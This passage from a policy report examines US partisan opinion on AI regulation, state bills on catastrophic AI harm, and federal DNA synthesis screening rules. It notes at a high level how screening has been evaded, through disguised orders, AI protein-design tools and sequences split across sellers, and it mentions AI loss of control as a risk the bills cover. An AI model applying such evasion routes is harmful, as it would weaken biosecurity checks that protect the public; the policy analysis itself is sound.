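| AI will harm own career opportunities and wages (May 2026) | Axios | 40% | 32% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 88% | 59% |

The first two rows come from different questions, so they may not show a sudden split. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were. If "somewhat concerned" answers count as well, the gap in Quinnipiac's poll shrinks to 11 points, with 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans concerned. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 question is more like Pew's, and 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited. That gap is again within the margin of error.

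Trump's return to office probably explains some of the difference. Pew also found in March 2025 that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, who were more inclined to trust the European Union. Axios found a similar shift in attitudes to companies, with OpenAI's reputation score one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm for AI might be reassuring his supporters.

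If so, a Democrat who thinks the government is doing too little may be judging the administration as much as the technology. The figures could reverse under a Democratic president. Majorities of both parties still expected fewer jobs and wanted more regulation in March 2026, so the parties differ mostly in how much they worry about jobs.

### Trump's voters and China

The largest disagreements about AI policy may lie inside the Republican coalition. In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* compared Trump voters who identify with his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement with those who do not. Among MAGA voters, 42% would put safety first even if China developed AI faster, and 42% would develop AI as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among the other Trump voters, 54% would put safety first. They were also more likely to think that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates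 (51%, compared with 42% of MAGA voters).

Few in either group wanted no rules at all. Only 13% of all Trump voters thought the federal government should leave AI to the market. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

Preemption is unpopular too. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would stop states from regulating AI, and the most common choice in both parties was to let states act until Congress does. But Politico found that 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Kamala Harris's voters wanted the federal government to set the rules, while about a quarter of each preferred the states. Voters seem to want a federal law, with states free to regulate until it passes.

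By September, Politico had found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were still split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that danger, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A rule is popular when voters see no drawback to it, but it loses some support when it could mean falling behind China.

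The same voters may still like the idea of working with China. In a YouGov poll of registered voters for the communications group ReThink Media and NTI, which favours such cooperation, 85% supported working with China to reduce the risks of AI. Nearly 80%, across party lines, thought it was in the interest of national security to work with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism (NTI (2026)). This is one of the few polls to mention bioterrorism by name, but the question also covered nuclear weapons, which Americans have feared since the 1940s, so the answers may not reflect concern about bioterrorism in particular.

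Support was much lower when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries and added the objection that China might carry on without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favour, and Republicans split 49% to 33%. In the Pew survey, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively. People can distrust a government and still want to negotiate with it, as Americans did with the Soviet Union, but a politician who defends such talks will have to answer the objection about China, which NTI's summary leaves out.

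### What an experiment would have to test

Researchers can isolate the effect of mentioning bioweapons by randomly assigning people to versions of a question that differ only in whether they mention bioweapons. Comparing different questions cannot show this effect, because the questions also differ in other ways.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether partisans would ignore bad news about their own side by telling some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. Learning about the deception increased support for halting the development of powerful AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) asked Americans and Germans about reasons for restricting what AI systems produce. It predicted that Republicans would resist restrictions meant to reduce bias but accept those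 made in the name of safety, which fits conservative talk of security and protection. The bioterrorism framing rests on almost exactly the same theory, although the study concerned AI-generated content, not weapons.

The conservative polling group America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The prospect of Chinese leadership in AI softened support for restrictions, but fast development remained a minority position. The group compared answers before and after people heard about China, without a random comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers only because the poll prompted them to.

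None of these studies isolates biological weapons, and the Zurich experiments on distraction used headlines about AI escaping human control. A better test would describe one policy, such as compulsory government tests before release, in identical words to everyone. Respondents would be randomly assigned to read one reason for the policy or none. The reasons would be that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, that a company might lose control of its system, that AI might treat job applicants unfairly, and that AI might put people out of work.

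If the gap in support between Republicans and Democrats is smaller among people who read about bioweapons than among people who were given no reason, the framing unites voters. If support rises equally in both parties, the framing persuades people but doesn't bring the parties closer together. If neither happens, its appeal is probably limited to Washington.

Such an experiment needs a large sample because it compares two gaps, each between two percentages, and the errors in all four percentages add up. With n people in each of the four groups and support near 50%, the standard error of the comparison is about 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the party gap, researchers would need a standard error of about 3.6 points, which means roughly 780 people from each party for each version. Five versions would require nearly 8,000 Democrats and Republicans, before any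 allowance for weighting, whereas the AI Policy Institute had about 700.

A test of framing would also work better with a policy that divides the parties. In the institute's poll, 72% of each party supported a bill requiring safety tests, so there was no party gap for a different framing to close. A licence requirement like the Romney group's might divide voters more. Researchers could also randomly vary which party proposed the policy. If support depended more on the sponsor than on the danger, a single prominent politician could weaken Congress's agreement on bioweapons by taking a side.

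### Wide agreement on a matter few vote on

An issue's salience is how much importance voters attach to it when they judge politicians. Pollsters commonly measure it by asking people to pick the most important problem from a list. Puck (2026), a news company, published a July poll in which 2% of voters put AI first and another 2% put it second.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine The Argument thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did.

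One explanation is that people do not fully believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. Another is that they believe it but don't think their vote could change anything. In either case, the percentages in favour of AI safety rules are weak evidence of whether voters would punish a senator who ignored them. An answer to a pollster, like a politician's statement on the five-grade scale, commits the person giving it to almost nothing.

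However, issues that rank low in polls can still affect elections. Taxes scored 4% and abortion 2% in the Puck poll, but politicians have won and lost elections over both. Voters may ignore an issue until a court ruling, a disaster or a well-funded campaign makes it urgent, and 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. An attack would presumably move biological weapons up the list quickly, as the anthrax letters did in 2001.

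Voters pay little attention to the issue for now, so members of Congress have little to gain from the hard work of passing a law. Organizations with a stake in it are more engaged, and Politico reported that political committees for and against regulation were spending millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections.

In a September 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents causing harm by themselves (Quinnipiac University Poll, second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* release, 2026). But "humans" could mean terrorists, foreign governments, technology companies or the respondent's own president. In the same release, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of people whom neither party has agreed to treat as an enemy.

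## How state legislators voted

Congress never voted on the Markey–Budd bills or the Romney group's bill, but legislators in California and New York have voted on bills that require AI companies to guard against mass casualties. Those votes show how much the two parties still agree when a bill imposes duties on companies.

### What the three bills covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills. The first, SB 1047, covered companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one, according to CalMatters (2024). The bill required them to test whether the model could enable a "critical harm". Its first example of such harm was the use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". Other examples included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight,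 if the damage was great enough.

The bill also required developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would have let the state attorney general hold them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024.

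SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, defines a "catastrophic risk" as the danger that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon is one of the ways this could happen. The bill's duties are lighter than those in SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced and costly systems to adopt and publish protocols against catastrophic harm. The state's emergency office collects reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general enforces the law, which also protects whistleblowers.

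New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined critical harm as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a safety plan and prompt reports of dangerous incidents, and it prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

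All three bills cover risks besides bioterrorism. SB 53, for example, also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies that listed inequality, misinformation and loss of control among the dangers. Votes on these bills therefore don't necessarily show how worried legislators were about bioterrorism.

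### The votes by party

Opposition to SB 1047 grew as it came closer to becoming law. The history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) begins with a Senate vote of 32–1 in May 2024. Three Assembly committees then approved the bill by 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. The full Assembly passed it by 48–16 in August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30–9. (News reports gave Assembly counts of 48–15 and 41–9, probably because members were still adding their votes.)

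SB 53 followed the same course. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republican senators voting yes (California Legislature, 2025). But the bill then consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and Wiener did not add the duty to publish safety protocols until July. The Senate approved the final version 29–8 in September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents must have switched from yes to no. The May vote is therefore poor evidence that Republicans supported regulating AI models.

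The best evidence of how each party voted comes from the California Assembly, whose journals list every member's vote. The journals do not give members' parties, so the Republican figures below come from matching names to parties. For comparison, the figures include three other AI bills that the Assembly considered on the same day as SB 1047. The New York figures are minimum counts of Republican yes votes, calculated from the vote totals. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so any yes votes beyond those numbers must have come from Republicans.

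| Bill and chamber | Subject | Vote | Republicans in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | Catastrophic harm | 48–16 | 2 of 17 | 12% |
| SB 53, California Assembly, September 2025 | Catastrophic harm | 59–7 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | Catastrophic harm | 58–1 | At least 17 of 22 | At least 77% |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | Catastrophic harm | 119–22 | At least 16 of 47 | At least 34% |
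| AB 2355, California Assembly, August 2024 | Labels on AI-generated political advertisements | 75–0 | 16 of 17 | 94% |
| SB 942, California Assembly, August 2024 | Tools for identifying AI-generated images, video and audio | 73–0 | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| SB 926, California Assembly, August 2024 | Fake sexual images of real people | 75–0 | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| SB 24-205, Colorado, May 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination | Passed both chambers | Party split not established | – |

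The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is the source for the votes on SB 1047 and the three bills from the same day, and the *Assembly Journal* (2025) is the source for the vote on SB 53.

Absences complicate the California figures. Six Republicans did not vote on SB 1047 and nine did not vote on SB 53. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly regardless of turnout, so not voting has the same practical effect as voting no, but doesn't put a member on record against a safety bill. Eleven Republicans voted on each bill, and the number in favor rose from two to four, which is too small a change to show much about the party as a whole.

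Members who voted on both bills make a better comparison, because their party and district stayed the same. Nine Republicans opposed SB 1047, and eight of them were still in the Assembly a year later. Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez switched to yes on SB 53, Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis voted no again, and the other four did not vote. The change was clearer among Democrats, seven of whom had opposed SB 1047 and none of whom opposed SB 53. Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia went from no to yes.

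Both bills concerned catastrophic harm, so that danger cannot explain why these members changed their minds. The later bill's lighter duties are a more likely reason, although the governor's support, changes in lobbying or another year of AI progress may also have influenced the members.

The three bills from the same day as SB 1047 are harder to reconcile with the idea that talk of catastrophe unites the parties. Two of them concerned misleading AI-generated content, which the parties in Washington were fighting over. Almost every Republican in the Assembly voted for them, and no member of either party voted against. SB 942 did burden industry by requiring large AI companies to offer a free detection tool. But a label on a political advertisement does not require officials to judge what is true, which Republicans objected to.

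New York's Republicans were much more willing than California's to support a catastrophe bill, even though the RAISE Act could have stopped a company from releasing a model. California's Republicans may have been more protective of an industry with its headquarters in their state. Timing may also have mattered, because New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the last days of its session, when members had little time to study bills. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

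Some Republicans voted for binding rules against catastrophic AI harm, though their number varied greatly by state and bill. These votes don't show how Republicans would vote if their support were needed. Democrats controlled the legislatures of all three states in the table and could pass these bills alone, so they had little reason to bargain for Republican votes. Democratic leaders also chose which bills reached the floor, and bills that die in committee never get a vote of the full chamber, which is a major source of bias in the roll calls.

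### Colorado's law on bias

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law against discrimination by AI. It covered software that played a substantial part in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and companies using the software had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Companies using the software also had to assess its effects, tell people about it, and let people appeal if they were turned down.

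The bill's lead sponsors were all Democrats, and their party held 46 of the 65 House seats and 23 of the 35 Senate seats, enough to pass it without Republican votes. The table doesn't break down votes by party, so it isn't proof that Republicans support bias bills less than catastrophe bills.

Support for the law was weak even among Democrats. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 but said he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and at a special session in August 2025 they postponed the law to the end of June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump singled it out in an executive order against state AI regulation, arguing that it might force models to give false results. In the spring of 2026 legislators turned to replacing it with narrower duties, mainly to notify the people affected.

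California's Democrats had similar trouble with bills on automated decisions, which passed the Assembly in 2024 and 2025 but stalled in the Senate without a final vote. Democrats held at least three-quarters of the Senate's seats both years, so Republican opposition could not have been the main obstacle. A bias rule applies to every employer, bank, hospital and landlord that uses the software, while SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers. The number of businesses that must comply may therefore explain as much of the difference in how the two subjects fared as the dispute over civil rights does.

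Republicans will also vote for a rule on AI bias if it fits their idea of discrimination. In June 2025 Texas, where they control the legislature and the governor's office, enacted a law that bars people from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a difference in impact is not enough to prove intent. An early draft resembled Colorado's approach, but its Republican author, Giovanni Capriglione, dropped most of the Colorado-style duties.

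### What opponents argued and how later bills answered

Critics of SB 1047 focused mainly on open models, whose developers cannot control the copies that other people download. Meta, which released its models openly, and academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University feared that developers would stop publishing their work if they were responsible for what other people did with it.

Wiener amended the bill in response. The new version limited the duty to shut a model down to copies the developer controlled, and it made anyone who spent $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. Many critics still opposed it, because the original developer had to take reasonable care before release and could be sued afterwards. Their worry had some basis, but it is awkward for the bioterrorism argument, because the developer's lack of control over an open model is also what would make the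 model especially useful to a terrorist.

SB 53 avoids the problem because it doesn't require a shutdown switch or forbid releases. A company can publish a model's weights as long as it publishes its safety protocols and reports on the model. This makes the law easier to accept but less protective, because a developer could accurately report a serious biological risk and still release the model.

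The second objection was cost. Most small companies were below SB 1047's spending thresholds, but investors argued that rising training costs would soon push today's start-ups over them. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* mentions criticism of the bill's "heavy-handed mandates". SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps fines at $1 million per violation, a small amount for companies of that size.

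Newsom wrote in his veto message that a rule based on a model's size and cost might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. The Romney framework's computing threshold had the same gap. So does SB 53, which still defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used in training, though it requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions as the technology changes.

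After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to design an alternative, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes. Li helped lead the group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, all of which appear in SB 53. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote.

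Opponents also argued that national security was a job for the federal government. OpenAI made this argument against SB 1047 in August 2024, and several California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, also objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present harms such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

The argument for federal regulation is particularly strong for biological weapons, because a state cannot access classified intelligence or control exports. It is less persuasive when Congress has passed no such regulation. SB 53 addresses the argument in part by allowing the state to accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

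New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Republican legislators had therefore voted for a stricter bill than the one that took effect.

### A Republican bill in Utah

Utah was a better test of Republican support because Republicans control its legislature and governor's office. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286, which would require the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and protecting children. Its transparency requirements were similar to those of SB 53, and a House committee approved it without opposition.

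Axios reported in February that the White House had then written to Utah's Senate leadership, saying it opposed the bill outright and did not believe amendments could fix it. The session ended in March without the bill becoming law. White House pressure may not have been the only cause, since Fiefia also faced industry opposition. But the administration objected to a bill from its own party that required companies to publish safety plans and did not mention equity or misinformation.

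Trump's December 2025 order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, had already made it riskier for Republican legislators to support such bills. California Republicans could vote against SB 53, or skip the vote, without affecting the result. Fiefia's Republican colleagues had enough votes to pass his bill, but doing so would have meant defying a president of their own party.

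## DNA synthesis screening across two administrations

Biden and then Trump ordered DNA synthesis screening, so it did not set Republicans against the White House as Fiefia's bill did. Screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of weapons use. Members of both parties have sponsored bills to make it mandatory, and some of the companies that would do it have asked Congress for such a law. Still, as of November 2026, no federal law required American companies to screen orders.

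### How a company checks an order

A laboratory no longer needs a sample of an organism to obtain one of its genes. It can send the gene's sequence, the order of its chemical units (nucleotides), to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from sequence data and purchased DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe this as the experiment that shifted the policy debate, because it showed that someone could rebuild a virus without a sample of it.

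Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint, since it is the stage at which a digital sequence, including one designed by AI, becomes physical material and a seller can still refuse. A typical check has four steps:

1. The customer places an order and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address. The company confirms these details and, for foreign orders, consults the government's lists of banned buyers.
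2. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It examines short stretches, called windows, so that a harmful piece cannot hide inside a longer harmless one. It also compares the proteins that the DNA could produce.
3. If part of the order matches, an expert reviews it, and the company asks who will use the material and why. Many legitimate laboratories study dangerous viruses, so a match leads to questions and not automatically to a refusal.
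4. If the answers do not settle the matter, the company refuses the order and reports it, usually to the FBI. It keeps a record in case investigators need one later.

Screening costs about $15 per order, according to an estimate cited in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026). That cost has stayed fairly constant while the price of DNA has fallen. One large company, Integrated DNA Technologies, ships about 90,000 custom short strands a day. Checking each one separately at that price would cost $1.35 million a day, although the true figure would be lower because a single order may contain many strands. Sellers care so much about the length at which screening starts because most of the market consists of short strands for routine laboratory work, and a low threshold would require screening all of them.

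The checks can also fail. In 2024 researchers including Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised material related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's main consortium called the test misleading, saying the companies had correctly vetted the customer and knew that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. The following year a team from Microsoft and several DNA and security companies showed that AI tools for designing proteins could help people evade some screening software. The team also helped write a patch, after which the software missed only 3% of the malicious orders in a second attempt. Epstein and colleagues' history covers both tests and does not reject screening. The tests do show that a company's promise to screen gives little assurance unless someone tests the software.

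### Guidance that nobody had to follow

Companies began screening before the government asked them to. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Sellers feared a disaster and badly written laws, so they formed a series of associations to agree on common checks. The most lasting, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, was founded in November 2009.

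Cost was a problem from the start. Earlier that year, two of the largest manufacturers had proposed a cheaper automatic check with no human review. Critics considered it weaker than the screening many firms already did, and the two companies dropped it by September.

The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first federal guidance on screening DNA orders in October 2010. It covered only double-stranded DNA and advised sellers to be able to detect a dangerous stretch as short as 200 nucleotides. The guidance had no legal force, but companies largely followed it, according to a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre. The study also noted that researchers with federal grants made up a very large share of American customers. Requiring those researchers to buy only from companies that screened would give sellers a strong reason to comply, without Congress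 having to pass a law. Biden and Trump both later took this approach.

The first Trump White House opened a review of the 2010 guidance in 2018, but the effort lapsed until the health department asked for public comments in August 2020. The Biden administration published a draft in 2022 and the final version in October 2023. The new guidance, which remained voluntary for sellers, lowered the threshold to 50 nucleotides and covered RNA, single strands, and benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The reasons included that biologists can easily convert RNA into DNA and that benchtop synthesizers had become more common (Federal Register, 2023).

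California and Maryland tried to go further. California passed a law in 2022 requiring its state university system to adopt guidance on buying from sellers with safeguards. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified sellers up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, argued for a federal rule instead of a patchwork of state laws, though Congress had no such rule ready. The sponsors withdrew the bill before a floor vote.

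### The Biden framework and Trump's order

Biden's October 2023 order on AI made the guidance a condition of federal research funding. Biden directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for sellers, and research funding agencies to require their grantees to buy from sellers that followed it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented its rules as a way to manage AI's risks so that the country could enjoy its benefits in biology. Officials revised the framework that September and set 26 April 2025 as its initial start date.

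Under the framework, a seller declared publicly or to its customers that it complied. *Key Policies*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the other duties as screening every order, vetting anyone who ordered a dangerous sequence or a benchtop machine, reporting suspicious orders, keeping records and protecting data. But almost nobody would check whether the declaration was true. Biden had told NIST to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither agency had finished when Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The center's guide for sellers (2025) told them to apply NIST's standards "where available" and to choose their own software.

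Agencies had nevertheless begun to apply the framework. The Department of Energy, for example, sent its grantees instructions in *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order is better known for restricting gain-of-function research, but it also required OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days and add ways of enforcing it. It set a November 2025 deadline for a strategy to extend screening to buyers without federal money.

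*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, credited Trump with speeding up the move towards compulsory screening. Trump's order was more ambitious than Biden's, but its immediate effect was to leave researchers unsure what the rules were. Epstein and colleagues write that it rescinded the 2024 framework. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework. Some researchers concluded that the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied, while others thought that the framework had already replaced that guidance, which would mean that nothing applied.

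Outside groups offered detailed advice before the 90 days were up. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang 2025), a research consortium proposed that from January 2026 grantees should buy only from sellers that had passed an independent test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked Congress to write the rule into law. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), it warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" might otherwise discourage sellers from investing in screening. The White House said in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that screening was still a priority, but it missed the August and November deadlines, and Epstein and colleagues were still waiting for both documents in June 2026.

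### What the 2026 policy changed

The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The 2026 column below follows *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis published a week later by NTI, which favours compulsory screening. The 2024 column also draws on accounts by Epstein and colleagues and Cerles and colleagues.

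| Feature | 2024 framework (Biden) | 2026 policy (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who may buy only from sellers that screen | The same, including organizations that receive the money through another grantee |
| Sequence length | 200 nucleotides at first, 50 from 13 October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Sellers vet the buyer | The machine must also refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
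| Verification | Sellers declare that they comply; NIST's standards were unfinished | NIST writes standards, approves screening software and tests sellers |
| Reporting | Sellers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Penalties | A condition of funding, without comparable penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility, with possible liability for fraud |
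| Start date | 26 April 2025 | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

Verification is the most important change. NIST will keep the official list of dangerous sequences and will "red-team" sellers by placing the kind of orders an attacker might place to see who catches them. That should expose companies that claim to screen orders but do little screening, which the Biden framework had no way to do.

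The penalties also give universities a reason to enforce the policy. It links compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Purchasing offices will now have to know where laboratories buy their DNA, which they previously had little reason to ask.

Weaker rules could have been in effect while the improvements were being made. Under the Biden schedule, sellers would have begun checking 50-nucleotide stretches in October 2026. The Trump policy will not apply fully until a year later, almost two and a half years after the first requirement was due to start.

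Specialists mostly welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, call it "long-awaited" and a big step in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. An article in Science gave the views of three scientists, which 王 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified checks. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one tool among many.

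The policy's largest gap is that, like the 2024 framework, it does not bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The new text says that officials should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. A terrorist is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the rule would stop one only if sellers that deal with grantees decide to screen all their customers. Sellers with only private customers have little reason to screen at all.

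Another gap, which Esvelt pointed out, is that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from several sellers. From October 2026, the 2024 framework would have asked sellers to check whether short pieces from multiple orders fit together, but a company cannot see what its customer has bought from a rival. Sentinel Bio's staff think recent advances in DNA assembly have made it unsafe to screen only gene-length orders. The specialists consulted by Cerles and colleagues still supported a threshold of 50 nucleotides, because a much lower one would cover a vast trade in routine materials and produce many false alarms.

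Gronvall also noted that the policy's controls on benchtop machines apply to new ones, and that it only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those that laboratories already own. Gronvall added that some ways of altering an organism require no synthetic DNA. Sentinel Bio's staff consider it necessary to secure benchtop machines, but they could not find anyone working on the problem full-time.

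The policy affects foreign sellers only indirectly, since they have to meet the American standard only if they want customers with federal grants. That may still matter a good deal, because Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15% of providers worldwide check sequences. The biggest companies hold most of the capacity and do screen, so the problem lies mainly with smaller firms, where a determined buyer would presumably look.

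### Who asked for a law

On 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), an unusual group asked Congress to close the gap for private buyers. The letter called for mandatory screening by companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it, and for records that would let investigators trace a threat to its source. The full text and signatures are in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology policy group that helped organize the letter.

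The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed. So did Emily Leproust, who runs Twist Bioscience, one of the main American DNA manufacturers, and Jason Gammack, who runs its competitor Ansa Biotechnologies. Signers on the right included the leaders of the Foundation for American Innovation and American Compass, and Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who once sought the Democratic presidential nomination, was among the signers on the left. Gerald Parker, who ran biosecurity at the Trump White House in 2025, and Beth Cameron, who held a similar post under Biden, also signed.

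DNA companies were concerned about competition. A firm that screens orders pays for software and experts, so a rival that doesn't screen can charge less. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges this disadvantage, according to NTI. Major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which would make every seller bear the cost. It would also reduce the chance of an attack traced to purchased DNA, which could ruin the market for the whole industry. The Romney group's AI bill had no comparable support among AI developers.

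Self-interest may also explain the AI executives' support. Their companies worry about people misusing models, and screening would reduce that danger by regulating a different industry. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of commitment than those of the DNA manufacturers, who were asking for rules that would bind their own companies. But the manufacturers also had something to gain. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. They suggest clear public standards from NIST and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small sellers would not have to build their own systems.

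Supporting the letter also required less agreement about AI than most AI policy does. "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI," the letter says, and it calls the evidence on present-day danger from AI "genuinely mixed". This helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside company leaders whose forecasts he has criticized. A senator who shares Cruz's scorn for talk of AI weapons could likewise vote for screening, since governments worried about synthetic viruses long before chatbots existed. A vote for screening would therefore not show that the senator saw AI as a bioterrorism threat.

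Epstein and colleagues describe a view among some scientists that screening requirements are largely performative, because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that buy synthetic DNA. This objection is stronger against the White House policy, which covers people the government already oversees, than against a law that would also cover private buyers. The letter's supporters could answer that the attacker they fear would not belong to a supervised laboratory.

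### The bills in Congress

Mehta and Hopkins argue that DNA synthesis screening had unusual momentum, counting 3 federal actions on it from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. They draw on the political scientist John Kingdon, who held that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. In their account, COVID-19, AI and experiments with rebuilt viruses had drawn attention to the problem, industry had supplied a working solution, and national security concerns had brought the parties together. They also mention an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, whose discovery led to calls for tighter controls.

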